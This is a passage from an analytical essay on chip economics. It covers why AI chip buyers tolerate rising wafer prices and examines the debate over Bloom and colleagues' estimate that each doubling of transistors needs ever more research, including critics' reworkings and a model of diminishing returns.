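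However, slower progress in general-purpose processors makes it easier to recover the cost of designing a specialised one. Thompson and Spanuth compare buying a specialised chip with buying a series of ordinary processors that keep improving. When ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year, a specialised chip that ran twice as fast had to sell about a million copies to be worth designing. At 8 per cent a year, it has to sell about 81,000. Companies are also still designing chips for the newest node. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expected four times as many finished designs in the second year of N2 as it had received at the same stage of N5.

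### Why buyers of AI chips pay anyway

Buyers of computing power have little reason to care what one transistor costs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares two flagship chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors. The H100 of 2022 sold for $34,000, six times the $5,700 price of the P100 of 2016, but it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Over a longer period, performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years. The gains came partly from denser chips and better designs, and partly from less precise numbers, with 8 or 4 bits where AI programs once used 32. Epoch AI considers the gains from lower precision nearly exhausted, so another seventeenfold improvement will be harder to get.

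Wafers are also a small part of the price of such a chip. A 300 mm wafer holds about 64 chips of 800 mm². If 45 per cent of them work, as in the earlier example with one defect per 1,000 mm², each good chip costs about $690 from a $20,000 wafer and $1,030 from a $30,000 wafer. The difference of roughly $340 is 1 per cent of the H100's launch price. The same rise in wafer price would increase the cost of a 100 mm² phone processor from about $35 to $52. That $17 increase is a much larger share of what a phone maker can charge for the processor, and it adds up to $1.7 billion on 100 million phones.

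Power matters more to data centre operators. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a site can use only as much electricity as its grid connection supplies. N2 needs 25 to 30 per cent less power than N3E at the same speed. If that saving applied to the whole chip, the same connection would support 33 to 43 per cent more computing. Bajarin argues that AI companies now buy chips based on throughput per watt and the revenue a cluster can earn. PhoneArena reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has publicly supported TSMC's price increases as "consistent with the value they deliver".

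AI demand has postponed the end of shrinking that the cost argument predicts, but it has not made transistors cheaper again. Bajarin thinks the leading edge would have faced a much harder limit without AI demand. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21 per cent. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that more customers were working on A14 than had worked on N2 at the same stage, Wallstreetcn reports.

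Dependence on one kind of customer is also a risk. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the trading platform eToro, warned in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending because of funding costs or slower development of new AI models. TSMC would still have to write off the machines it is buying now over the same five years, but across fewer wafers.

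## The view that each doubling takes ever more research

Before a chipmaker pays for the fab for a new node, it pays for years of its own research and, through the price of the machines, its suppliers' research. The best-known estimate of how fast this research has grown comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. They kept the figure in the version published three years later in a leading economics journal, according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). Even the economists' sharpest critics agree that the research behind each doubling has grown, but they dispute how much it has grown and what the growth means.

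### How the economists arrived at 18

Bloom and colleagues set out to test a theory of economic growth. Many growth models rest on the following equation, and assume that research productivity in it never changes:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If that is right, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year indefinitely. Economists already knew that research in the United States had grown enormously since the 1930s while economic growth had not sped up. Defenders of the theory replied that a larger economy makes more products, so the research devoted to each product may not have grown at all. Chips are one product with a long record, so economists could use them to check this.

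The economists assumed a growth rate of 35 per cent for every year from 1971 to 2014, rather than measuring each year's progress, because the number of transistors on new processors follows nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Economists usually quote growth as if it compounded continuously, so this rate is equivalent to 41 per cent compounded once a year, or a doubling every two years. Although the paper's summary refers to density, the economists counted transistors per processor, so they attributed to research the gains from larger chips as well as denser ones.

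To measure research effort, the economists collected the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment around the world, mostly from Compustat, a database of company accounts. Many of these companies also did research on other things, so the economists looked up the share of each company's patents in H01L, the patent class for semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010 as the company branched out.

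They used these shares to build two measures of research spending. The narrow measure multiplies every company's spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, so it counts only 8 per cent of Intel's 2010 spending. The broad measure counts all the research of specialised chipmakers such as Intel and applies the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung.

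Finally, they divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number of such people the money could have hired. The average income was $48,450 in 1995 and $92,898 in 2015, according to Nintil, a blog that reworked the economists' data. A laboratory with a budget of $48 million in 1995 therefore counts as about 1,000 researchers, as does one with $93 million in 2015.

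Growth models are the reason for adjusting research spending by wages instead of consumer prices. In many of these models, a given quantity of people and equipment produces a given amount of improvement, and both get better as the economy advances. Wages rise at about the same rate as the economy's technology. A laboratory whose budget just keeps up with wages should therefore deliver the same percentage improvement every year, and one whose budget outpaces wages should deliver ever faster progress.

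Research effort in chips outpaced wages by a factor of 18. Under the theory, the growth rate should also have risen 18-fold, and by 2014 the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling about every six weeks. It was still doubling about every two years, so research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. That is a fall of 6.8 per cent a year, or a halving about every ten years. (How far productivity falls with each doubling, instead of with each year, is a separate measure, β, and chips do much better on it.)

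### Why this is not 18 times as many people

Newspapers reported the result as a headcount. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that Moore's law now takes "18 times as many scientists as it did in the 1970s". The economists' own summary encourages that reading by referring to the number of researchers, but they calculated that number from spending rather than by counting people.

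Research budgets also pay for test wafers, scanners, chemicals, software and buildings. A laboratory that employs 500 people at the average graduate wage and spends as much on equipment as on wages counts as 1,000 effective researchers. If equipment took a growing share of research budgets after 1971, as it probably did because scanners became more expensive, then the number of people rose by a factor of less than 18.

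Lower wages abroad have the opposite effect. The economists calculated the effective number of researchers at Taiwanese, Korean and European companies by dividing their budgets by an American income. If an engineer in Taiwan costs half as much as an American graduate, the same budget employs twice as many people as the calculation assumes. Much leading-edge research moved to Asia over the period, so the headcount there may have grown faster than the effective number.

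The Register added that each researcher had become 18 times less effective at generating economic value, which the economists did not measure either. They measured output as the percentage growth in transistors. A 1 per cent improvement was worth far more in 2014 than in 1971 because companies sold so many more chips, which is one reason companies kept paying for research that produced less and less progress per dollar.

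### How the answer changes with the counting

The table first lists several alternative estimates that the economists published. The last three rows keep the central measure of spending and change another part of the method. The *Online Appendix* (Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives the yearly rates for the two rows on wages, and the working paper gives the rate for the row on duplication. The overall factors in these three rows follow from those rates.

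| How research is counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 (factor) | Fall per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 18 | 6.8% | 10 |
| Narrow measure | 8 | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and newer memory and consumer-chip makers at half weight | 11 | 5.6% | 12 |
| Broad, with the same companies at half weight | 26 | 7.6% | 9 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347 | 13.6% | 5 |
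| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352 | 13.6% | 5 |
| Wages assumed to rise 1 percentage point a year faster | about 12 | 5.8% | 12 |
| Income per person (GDP) used instead of wages | about 11 | 5.6% | 12 |
| Allowing for duplicated work | about 9 | 5.1% | 14 |

The rows on wages address a weakness in converting research spending into numbers of researchers. Far more Americans went to college in 2014 than in 1971, so the average graduate may have become less exceptional, and average graduate pay may have risen more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability. Dividing spending by too low a wage makes research effort look too large. The row on duplication assumes that some researchers repeat each other's work, so that doubling the effort yields only 1.7 times the ideas. Each change lowers the estimate by a third to a half, and some of them could apply together.

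The figures for Intel are so high because in 1971 the company was three years old and accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the research spending that the economists counted. A company that starts from almost nothing and grows into the industry's largest research spender shows a huge rise in effort even if the industry's effort stays flat. The Intel rows therefore reflect Intel's growth and provide hardly any evidence about the difficulty of the research.

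A milder form of the same problem affects any estimate that leaves out companies that were important early on. The best example is an earlier draft by Bloom and colleagues from January 2017, which put the rise in research effort at 78-fold and the fall in research productivity at 10 per cent a year. Their lowest alternative estimate for the whole industry was 25-fold, but by September their central estimate was 18-fold.

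The January draft had left out AT&T, IBM and other conglomerates, which did much of the early research on chips. The economists wrote at the time that they were trying to extract these companies' semiconductor research from patent data. Intel's share of the 1971 total fell from 2.7 per cent in the January draft to 0.4 per cent in the September one. If Intel's own spending figure stayed the same, the 1971 total grew nearly sevenfold between drafts. The 2014 total must then have grown by only about half, because the ratio of the two totals fell from 78 to 18. The paper does not give this explanation, but adding the conglomerates' early research was very probably the main reason the ratio fell.

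The January draft had captured only about 15 per cent of the 1971 research that the economists later counted. Some of that year's research may still be missing, for example from companies that never published accounts, or from government and university laboratories. If half of the early research were missing, the rise would be ninefold rather than 18-fold. To eliminate the rise entirely, the September figures would have to omit 94 per cent of the 1971 research and none of the 2014 research. On the narrow measure, they would have to omit 88 per cent. Omissions that large are hard to believe now that the figures include the conglomerates.

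Leaving out companies can also make the estimate too low. By 2014 Apple was designing its own processors, but Nintil points out that its chip research is hard to separate from the rest of its research. A fuller count for recent years would raise the 18-fold estimate.

The research totals also combine memory with logic. Companies such as Micron and SK hynix do most of their research on memory chips, but the measure of output is the number of transistors on a processor. Giving these companies and the conglomerates half weight raises the estimate from 8 to 11 on the narrow measure and evidently from 18 to 26 on the broad one, because the conglomerates mattered most in 1971. The economists published no estimate that reduces the weight of the memory makers alone. But even halving the entire 2014 total and leaving 1971 unchanged would give 4 on the narrow measure and 9 on the broad one.

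### Four assumptions that make the rise disappear

The most detailed criticism came in September 2021, when the independent writers Guzey, Rischel and colleagues published *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They thought it implausible that research effort per doubling had stayed constant, but argued that the estimate of an 18-fold rise was fragile, and showed that four assumptions could turn the rise into a fall by half.

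They start with the economists' own narrow measure, which lowers the figure from 18 to 8. Then they suppose that semiconductor research has spread to twice as many uses, such as solar cells, sensors and light-emitting diodes, so that only half of what the patent class covers still concerns transistors on chips. This lowers the figure to 4. They also suppose that the best engineers have moved to software, so that a typical chip researcher has fallen from the top 0.25 per cent of ability to the top 0.75 per cent and has a quarter as many ideas, which lowers it to 1. Finally, they suppose that older, more bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to find ideas and get them into production, which lowers it to 0.5.

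The narrow measure may be the better one for research on manufacturing, but it excludes much of Intel's work on circuits and processor design, without which extra transistors would be useless. The spread to other uses is real, though the factor of two is a guess. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, calculates that for research to be as productive as ever, the share of semiconductor research aimed at packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100 per cent to about 5. He doubts that it did. The corresponding share of Intel's patents fell almost that far, from 75 per cent to 8, so he may be too confident about single companies. But the narrow measure already allows for this shift and still gives a factor of 8.

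The argument about talent is harder to settle. Bloom and colleagues believe that dividing spending by wages mostly corrects for differences in ability, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates. Guzey and colleagues take the size of the effect from a long-running study of mathematically gifted American children, in which the top 0.25 per cent were 6 to 18 times as likely as those between the top 0.75 and 1 per cent to earn a science doctorate, obtain a patent or publish scientific work. The study shows that small differences in ability can matter a lot, but it doesn't show whether chip researchers became less able after 1971, and the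 whole factor of 4 depends on whether they did.

The last two assumptions also change the question. If chipmakers need more money for each doubling because their best people left for Google and their managers got slower, then research productivity has fallen, as Bloom and colleagues report, and only the explanation is different. Someone who wants to know whether new ideas have become harder to find should subtract these effects. A chipmaker budgeting for the next node should not, because it will be hiring from today's engineers and running today's organisation. It should adjust only for the narrowing of the research, which leaves a rise somewhere between 4 and 8.

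The economists asked in their reply, which Guzey and colleagues printed with the essay, whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 as in 2005. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that nothing changed, but it does little to defend the figure of 18 against 8 or 4.

### Which companies do the research

Nintil asks whether Intel alone is responsible for the result. Intel spent far more on research than any other company in the data, and its spending rose 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, while that of AMD, its main rival in processors, rose 2.4-fold. AMD then overtook Intel. From 2016 to 2020, by one benchmark, the speed of AMD's processors on a single task rose sixfold, while that of Intel's rose 1.5-fold. Intel may therefore have become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. But AMD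 started far behind, and it paid TSMC to make its chips. The data also include companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, whose chips do not set records for transistor counts.

To avoid these problems, Nintil kept only TSMC and the makers of chip equipment, which work on manufacturing and do not design processors. Their research spending rose about 15.6-fold between 1995 and 2015, but graduate pay rose 1.9-fold, so research effort rose 8.1-fold. This is about the same as the economists' narrow estimate of 8, so Nintil concludes that their result stands.

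The match is a coincidence, because the narrow estimate covers 43 years and the one for TSMC and its suppliers covers only 20. An 8.1-fold rise in 20 years is more than 10 per cent a year, against 4.8 per cent for the narrow measure. At the faster rate, research productivity halves in under seven years. But that rate probably overstates the trend, because TSMC was a small company in 1995 and part of the growth in its research replaced research that Motorola, AMD and others did while they still ran leading-edge fabs. Even so, research effort still rises when Intel is left out.

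### Whether progress means a percentage

The calculation also depends on what counts as a constant amount of progress. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. They concede that this definition is convenient and that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Guzey and colleagues calculate productivity on the alternative assumption that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, while research effort rose 18-fold, so on this assumption research became 64,000 times more productive. (At a steady percentage rate, a 1.16-million-fold increase is a doubling every 2.1 years, close to the economists' figure of two years.) A *Must-Read* note from Equitable Growth, an American research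 organisation, makes a similar complaint. It estimates that chips went through about 25 doublings, and argues that no one should be surprised if going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did.

Clancy explains the objection with cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their collection grows by 10 per cent a year when it has ten recipes and by 1 per cent when it has a hundred, though inventing a recipe has become no harder. He answers that growth models already allow for this, because they assume the cooks' equipment improves along with the economy, which should be enough to keep the percentage steady. He adds that people have come to expect steady percentage growth, such as computers doubling in speed every few years, and want to know what it takes to sustain it.

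Chip manufacturing gives a better answer than either, because the analogy with recipes fails there. When a fab learns to print lines 30 per cent narrower, every transistor shrinks at once, and about twice as many fit whether the chip started with 3,500 or 134,000. A manufacturing improvement therefore naturally raises the number of transistors by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The choice of unit is much more debatable for medicine, where Bloom and colleagues themselves switch to counting years of life saved.

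Guzey and colleagues make a stronger point about the constant 35 per cent. Because the economists held output growth fixed at that rate, their 18-fold fall in research productivity is simply the inverse of the 18-fold rise in spending. Apart from what companies spent, nothing that happened to chips between 1971 and 2014 could have changed the result. The economists reply, correctly, that any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall steeper.

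Bloom and colleagues also made an estimate that does not assume a growth rate. They used growth in the American semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, a standard measure of efficiency. This is the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contribution of extra labour, equipment and materials. They smoothed it and compared it with research spending five years earlier, to allow for the time ideas take to reach a factory. With the two alternative wage adjustments in the table, research productivity fell by 4.4 to 4.6 per cent a year from 1975 to 2011, or about fivefold in all. This is a smaller decline than in the estimate that assumes a growth rate. Guzey and colleagues criticise the use of total factor productivity, noting that for the whole American economy it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a processor rose 38-fold.

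### Counting computing power instead

Richard Jones, who dates the end of rapid growth in computing power to 2004, thinks the economists should have measured that power instead of transistors, and that doing so makes their case stronger. Using their spending data, corrected for inflation but not for wages, he calculates in Soft Machines that the research needed to double the power of a processor has risen by about 18 per cent a year, both for the whole industry and for Intel alone. At that rate, the research spending needed for each doubling of power doubles roughly every four years.

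Jones acknowledges that his calculation is crude because he used each year's figures without smoothing them. Part of the difference from the economists' 6.8 per cent comes from the correction for inflation, since wages rise faster than prices. The rest reflects slower progress, over which researchers had limited control. The end of Dennard scaling would have slowed improvements in processors however much the industry had spent. Jones also notes that research spending levelled off around 2000, shortly before the growth in computing power slowed, and picked up again from 2010. The pause in spending growth may have slowed progress, but heat had become a limit at about the same time, so the timing alone cannot separate the two causes.

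Jones estimated that the next doubling of processor power would cost more than $100 billion. Intel spent $12 billion on research in 2015, when processors were taking about eight years to double in power. At that rate, Intel alone would spend $96 billion per doubling, nearly as much as his estimate. Companies can sustain such spending only if they expect to earn it back, and Jones concluded that the industry was close to the point where they would not. Demand for AI chips has since kept the leading companies spending.

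### A rough extension past 2014

The economists' series ends in 2014, just before density growth slowed. TSMC's logic density rose 1.9-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about 13 per cent a year by the economists' convention, compared with the 35 per cent they assumed. At that rate, research productivity would have fallen to about 37 per cent of its 2014 level even if research effort had not grown since.

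The same amount of research costs more each year as pay rises. Graduate pay rose by 3.3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2015. If it kept rising at that rate, a company that spent $12 billion on research in 2015, as Intel did, had to spend about $16.6 billion in 2025 to buy the same effort. A company whose budget rose by less was cutting its research by this measure, even if it was spending a record amount.

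If effort instead kept growing at its old pace, research productivity fell much further. The table below shows three cases for 2014 to 2025, in which effort did not grow, grew by 4.8 per cent a year (the narrow measure) or grew by 6.8 per cent a year (the central estimate). The last column is the result multiplied by the fall that the economists found up to 2014.

| Growth in research effort, 2014–2025 | Effort in 2025 (2014 = 1) | Research productivity in 2025 (2014 = 1) | Total fall since 1971 (factor) |
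|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.37 | 22 (narrow) to 49 (central) |
| 4.8% a year | 1.7 | 0.22 | about 37 (narrow) |
| 6.8% a year | 2.1 | 0.18 | about 100 (central) |

These rows are scenarios, and which one is closest depends on how spending at Intel, TSMC, Samsung and ASML actually changed after 2014. They also combine two measures, the economists' count of transistors per processor and TSMC's figures for transistors per unit of area. Companies have made up for some of the slowdown in density with larger packages, so a count of transistors per product would show a smaller fall. Some of the past decade's research went into backside power, stacking and packaging, which bring gains in speed, power or system size that logic density does not measure.

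## The view that chip research still pays unusually well

Bloom and colleagues, whose paper gives the 18-fold figure, also make the best case for chip research. They ask why anyone would put so much money into a field where research productivity was falling faster than in the economy as a whole. They answer that productivity fell fast because companies increased their research so much every year, which used up the easier improvements sooner. Each doubling of output took a smaller increase in research for chips than for almost anything else in the paper.

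### A model in which ideas get harder to find

Economists who expect research productivity to fall as a technology improves write the growth equation like this:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip, and S is research effort. The constant α sets the scale. Research productivity is α × A^(−β), and the exponent β determines how fast it falls as A rises. When β is 0, productivity doesn't fall. When β is 0.2, it halves each time A grows 32-fold, because 32^0.2 = 2. When β is 1, it halves with every doubling of A.

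If A grows by the same percentage every year, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant as well. Research effort must then grow just fast enough to make up for the falling productivity:

growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

From 1971 to 2014, research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and the number of transistors by 35 per cent, so β = 7/35 = 0.2. Effort doubled about every ten years and the number of transistors every two, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors. This ratio, the return to research, equals 1/β in steady growth. Each doubling of transistors took only about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before (2^0.2 = 1.15).

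The table compares chips with other cases in the working paper. For each crop, Bloom and colleagues give one figure that counts only research on better seeds and another that also counts research on protecting the crop from pests and disease.

| What research improved | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Return to research in steady growth (1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
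| Sales of listed American firms, over three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Productivity of the US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.3 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.15–0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.15–0.2 |
| Cotton yields, seeds only, 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | rose by 1.3% | −0.9 | no diminishing returns |

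Bloom and colleagues write that chips have the smallest β of all their cases. Their table contains one exception, the broader measure for cotton, where research became more productive. No other case has a β close to that of chips. For the whole economy, β is 3.4, which means that doubling productivity takes about 11 times as much research effort. Their later online appendix adds estimates of β for agriculture as a whole, which range from 1.5 to 2.8 depending on whose research and which wages they use.

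Corn makes a good comparison because farmers also raised output by packing more into the same area. Clancy points out that an Iowa corn plant yielded about as much in 2020 as in 1963, but farmers now grow more than twice as many plants on each acre. Corn research grew between 6-fold and 20-fold, depending on what he counts, while yields doubled roughly once. Chip research grew 18-fold, and the number of transistors doubled almost 22 times. One plausible reason is that transistors had much more room to shrink. A plant needs a certain amount of light and soil, whereas the finest lines on a chip in 1975 were still about 20,000 atoms wide.

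### Why productivity fell so fast anyway

In steady growth, research productivity falls at exactly the rate at which research effort rises. A fast fall may therefore mean that a field is difficult or that companies are spending heavily on it, and β distinguishes the two explanations. Bloom and colleagues attribute the fall in chips to heavy spending. Computers are useful in nearly every industry, so demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra research worthwhile even as each unit of research achieved less.

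If chip research had grown by only 4.3 per cent a year, the rate they find for research in the whole US economy, the number of transistors would have grown by about 22 per cent a year with the same β, doubling roughly every three years. Research productivity would have fallen by 4.3 per cent a year, less than the 5.3 per cent they find for the economy. Chips would have looked like a healthier field by that measure, although the only difference would have been slower progress.

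### What the 1971 research effort would have achieved

The model also gives an estimate of how much chips would have improved if research had never grown. Holding S constant and solving the equation gives

A = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where A starts at 1 in 1971, g is the initial growth rate of 35 per cent and t is the number of years since then. With β at 0.2, this is (1 + 0.07t)^5.

| Year | Transistors on a chip at constant effort (1971 = 1) | Growth rate in that year | Transistors with effort growing as it did (1971 = 1) |
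|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 32 | 17.5% | about 150 |
| 2000 | about 240 | 12% | about 22,000 |
| 2014 | about 1,000 | 9% | about 3.3 million |

If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors on a processor would still have risen a thousandfold by 2014, but only to about the number on an actual processor from 1991. To gain the other 23 years of progress, the industry did about six times as much research in total as it would have done at the 1971 level. Even constant effort would have required spending to rise with graduate pay.

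Whether effort rose 18-fold or 8-fold matters much less for this calculation than for the fall in productivity. With the economists' narrow measure of spending, effort grew by 4.8 per cent a year, β is 0.14 and constant effort gives a 3,500-fold rise. With the highest of their industry-wide measures, effort grew by 7.6 per cent a year, β is 0.22 and the rise is 800-fold. If Bloom and colleagues overstated the growth of research, as critics think, then chip research paid even better than the paper suggests.

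*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to study whether AI research could speed itself up. In the model, 1 − β measures how strongly the existing level of a technology helps researchers add to it. With constant research effort, growth accelerates if this figure is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, which the paper calls "fizzling out". The paper describes the figure as well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, but it is 0.8 for chips, compared with −2.4 for the whole economy, so progress in chips would have slowed far more gently.

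### Allowing for duplicated work

To allow for researchers who repeat each other's work, economists add a second exponent, λ (lambda):

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the effort at a given moment doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by only about 1.7. Bloom and colleagues use 1 in their main estimates. They think duplication is worse when a field doubles its research in a single year than when it grows gradually, and they note that economists have not agreed on a value. Some economists have considered values above 1, on the grounds that researchers learn from each other.

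Their alternative estimate, a fall in research productivity of 5.1 per cent a year, sets λ at 0.75 and lowers β for chips from 0.19 to 0.15. Each doubling of research effort still yields five doublings of transistors, because that figure is the ratio of two growth rates in the data. With λ in the model, the return to research is λ/β instead of 1/β. Part of the diminishing returns is now explained by researchers getting in each other's way, and less by the remaining ideas being harder.

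This matters for the constant-effort estimate because a laboratory that never grows doesn't suffer from extra duplication. With λ at 0.75, constant effort would have produced about 2,900 times as many transistors by 2014, and with λ at 0.5 about 11,000 times as many. Nobody can tell from this record which value is right, because effort and transistor counts both grew smoothly for 43 years, and economists can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from smooth growth. To measure λ on its own, they would need a sudden jump or drop in research and clear data on what followed.

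### DeLong's objection

In the Equitable Growth note, the economist Brad DeLong found a 25-fold rise in research effort over 25 doublings unsurprising. (The 25-fold figure comes from an early draft of the paper.) He thinks it odd to treat exponential growth as normal and call any departure from it "harder". In a second note, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he accepts that progress is getting harder under the specification Bloom and colleagues chose, but asks why that should be the benchmark.

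DeLong's alternative, in which each unit of research adds a fixed number of transistors, is the special case of the model where β is 1. A steady research effort from 1971 would then have increased the number of transistors about 16-fold by 2014. In the growth models that Bloom and colleagues set out to test, β is 0, and the same effort would have produced the full three-millionfold increase. With the estimated β of 0.2, it would have produced a thousandfold increase. Chip research therefore did far worse than those models assume, but far better than it would have under linear progress.

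DeLong's figures give nearly the same β as Bloom and colleagues'. If effort rises 25-fold while density doubles 25 times, each doubling takes 14 per cent more research than the last, and β is 0.19. Their disagreement is mostly about what "harder" means, and one can accept the estimate without settling that question.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defends the paper by pointing out that the paper's benchmark is not a fixed number of researchers. This does not answer DeLong's question, because economists still have to choose which rate of progress to treat as normal.

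### How much depends on the measure of output

The value of β depends on the unit in which economists measure progress. Density rises with the square of how narrow the lines are, so if A measured the narrowness of a line instead of the number of transistors per unit of area, it would have grown half as fast, and the same research would give a β of 0.4. Comparing chips with corn by β is therefore less exact than the table suggests, because doubling transistor density and doubling yield are not equally useful.

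But the gap is too wide for the choice of unit to close easily. Chip research would have had the same β as research in the whole economy only if useful output had grown by just 2 per cent a year, or about 2.4-fold between 1971 and 2014. Computers improved much more than that on any reasonable measure.

Leaving out the gains from larger chips makes little difference. If chips had grown tenfold in area over the period, density would have grown by about 30 per cent a year instead of 35, and β would be 0.23.

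The industry's total factor productivity gives a less favourable result. With two alternative wage adjustments, β is 0.3 in the online appendix, which means productivity doubles a bit more than three times for each doubling of research effort. The transistor count gives a β of about 0.17 with the same adjustments. With the paper's main wage series, research effort grows a percentage point faster, and the β for productivity would be between 0.3 and 0.4. Part of the difference between the two measures probably comes from how the industry is defined. Official statistics count the makers of chip equipment separately, so when a better scanner sells for a correspondingly higher price, chipmakers' own productivity need not rise.

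Estimates based on prices are the most favourable. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), drawing on work by the economists Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, reports that quality-adjusted chip prices fell by more than half every year at the peak in the 1990s. At that pace, and with research growing by 7 per cent a year, β would be 0.1 or less. But this was the industry's best period, and competition among chipmakers can push prices down without new research.

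The next table applies the same method to the estimates of processor speed, transistor cost and TSMC's logic density already described, some from before 2014 and some from after. It assumes that research effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year throughout. Growth rates are continuously compounded, as the economists' are. Costs appear as transistors per dollar, so that a higher number always means progress.

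| Output | Period | Growth per year | β | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 1971–2014 | 35% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Speed of general-purpose processors | 1984–2003 | 42% | 0.16 | 6 |
| Speed of general-purpose processors | 2011–2014 | 9% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Transistors per dollar, with a new node every three years | before the mid-1990s | 24% | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Transistors per dollar, with a new node every two years | after the mid-1990s | 36% | 0.2 | 5 |
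| TSMC logic density | 2020–2025 | 13% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| TSMC logic density, N2 to A14 | 2025–2028 (planned) | 6% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Logic transistors per dollar of production cost, N5 to N2 | 2020–2025 | about 1% | 5 to 6 | 0.2 |

Until the early 2000s, every measure in the table gives a β between about 0.15 and 0.3, so the argument that chip research had unusually high returns did not depend on which measure was used. Since then the measures have diverged. For density, the most recent figures put β near 1, and for the production cost of a transistor, β is about as high as for corn. The cost figure depends on a rough estimate of TSMC's margins. If cost is measured for mixed chips instead of pure logic, transistors have become more expensive and β has no sensible value.

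Soft Machines attributes much of the slowdown in processors to companies being unable to keep raising research spending so steeply. If so, β could have stayed the same, because slower growth in research would itself slow progress. The model allows a rough check of this for density.

### Whether the slowdown fits the old β

With the old β of 0.2, density growth would have slowed only gradually even if chip research had stopped growing in 2014, and would have averaged 22 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025. TSMC's logic density grew by 13 per cent a year. Any growth in research after 2014 would make the gap larger. Either density has become harder to improve than the past record suggested, or companies have moved much of their research to other things.

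Dividing 7 by the recent growth rate wrongly treats a slowdown as steady growth. Research effort grows at β times the rate of A only when that rate is constant. While progress is slowing, research productivity falls faster than effort rises, so the division understates how quickly returns are diminishing. The error can be large in the first years of a slowdown.

A better estimate compares how far research productivity fell with how far density rose. From N16 in 2015 to N2 in 2025, TSMC's logic density rose about ninefold, while its annual growth rate fell from roughly 35 to 13 per cent. If research effort kept growing at 6.8 per cent a year, it nearly doubled over the decade, and research productivity fell to about 19 per cent of its 2015 level, which gives a β of about 0.75. If effort did not grow at all, β was about 0.45. Both values lie between the 0.2 of the earlier decades and the value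 of around 1 calculated from the latest growth rates. The latest rates may still be the better guide, since density growth has slowed with nearly every new node since 2018.

The physical limits on gate pitch and memory cells could explain a higher β. With a single fixed β, the thirtieth doubling is harder than the tenth by a predictable amount, whether or not parts of the transistor have reached a limit.

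Defenders of chip research can reply that density is now the wrong thing to measure. Much of the industry's recent research has gone into packaging, power and specialised processors. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every two and a half years, which is growth of 28 per cent a year. Assuming, as before, that research effort grew 6.8 per cent a year, β would be 0.25, not far from the historical value. However, part of the improvement came from calculating with less precise numbers, a source of gains that Epoch AI considers nearly used up. Research on AI chips has also probably grown faster than 6.8 per cent a year, which would raise β.

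Even at a β of 1, a doubling of research on chips would come with one doubling of density. The corresponding figure for the American economy since 1930 is about a third of a doubling. Chip research could therefore have lost most of its old advantage and still yield more doublings than research in general, though this comparison ignores what each doubling is worth.

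## Whether research effort or factories and time set the pace

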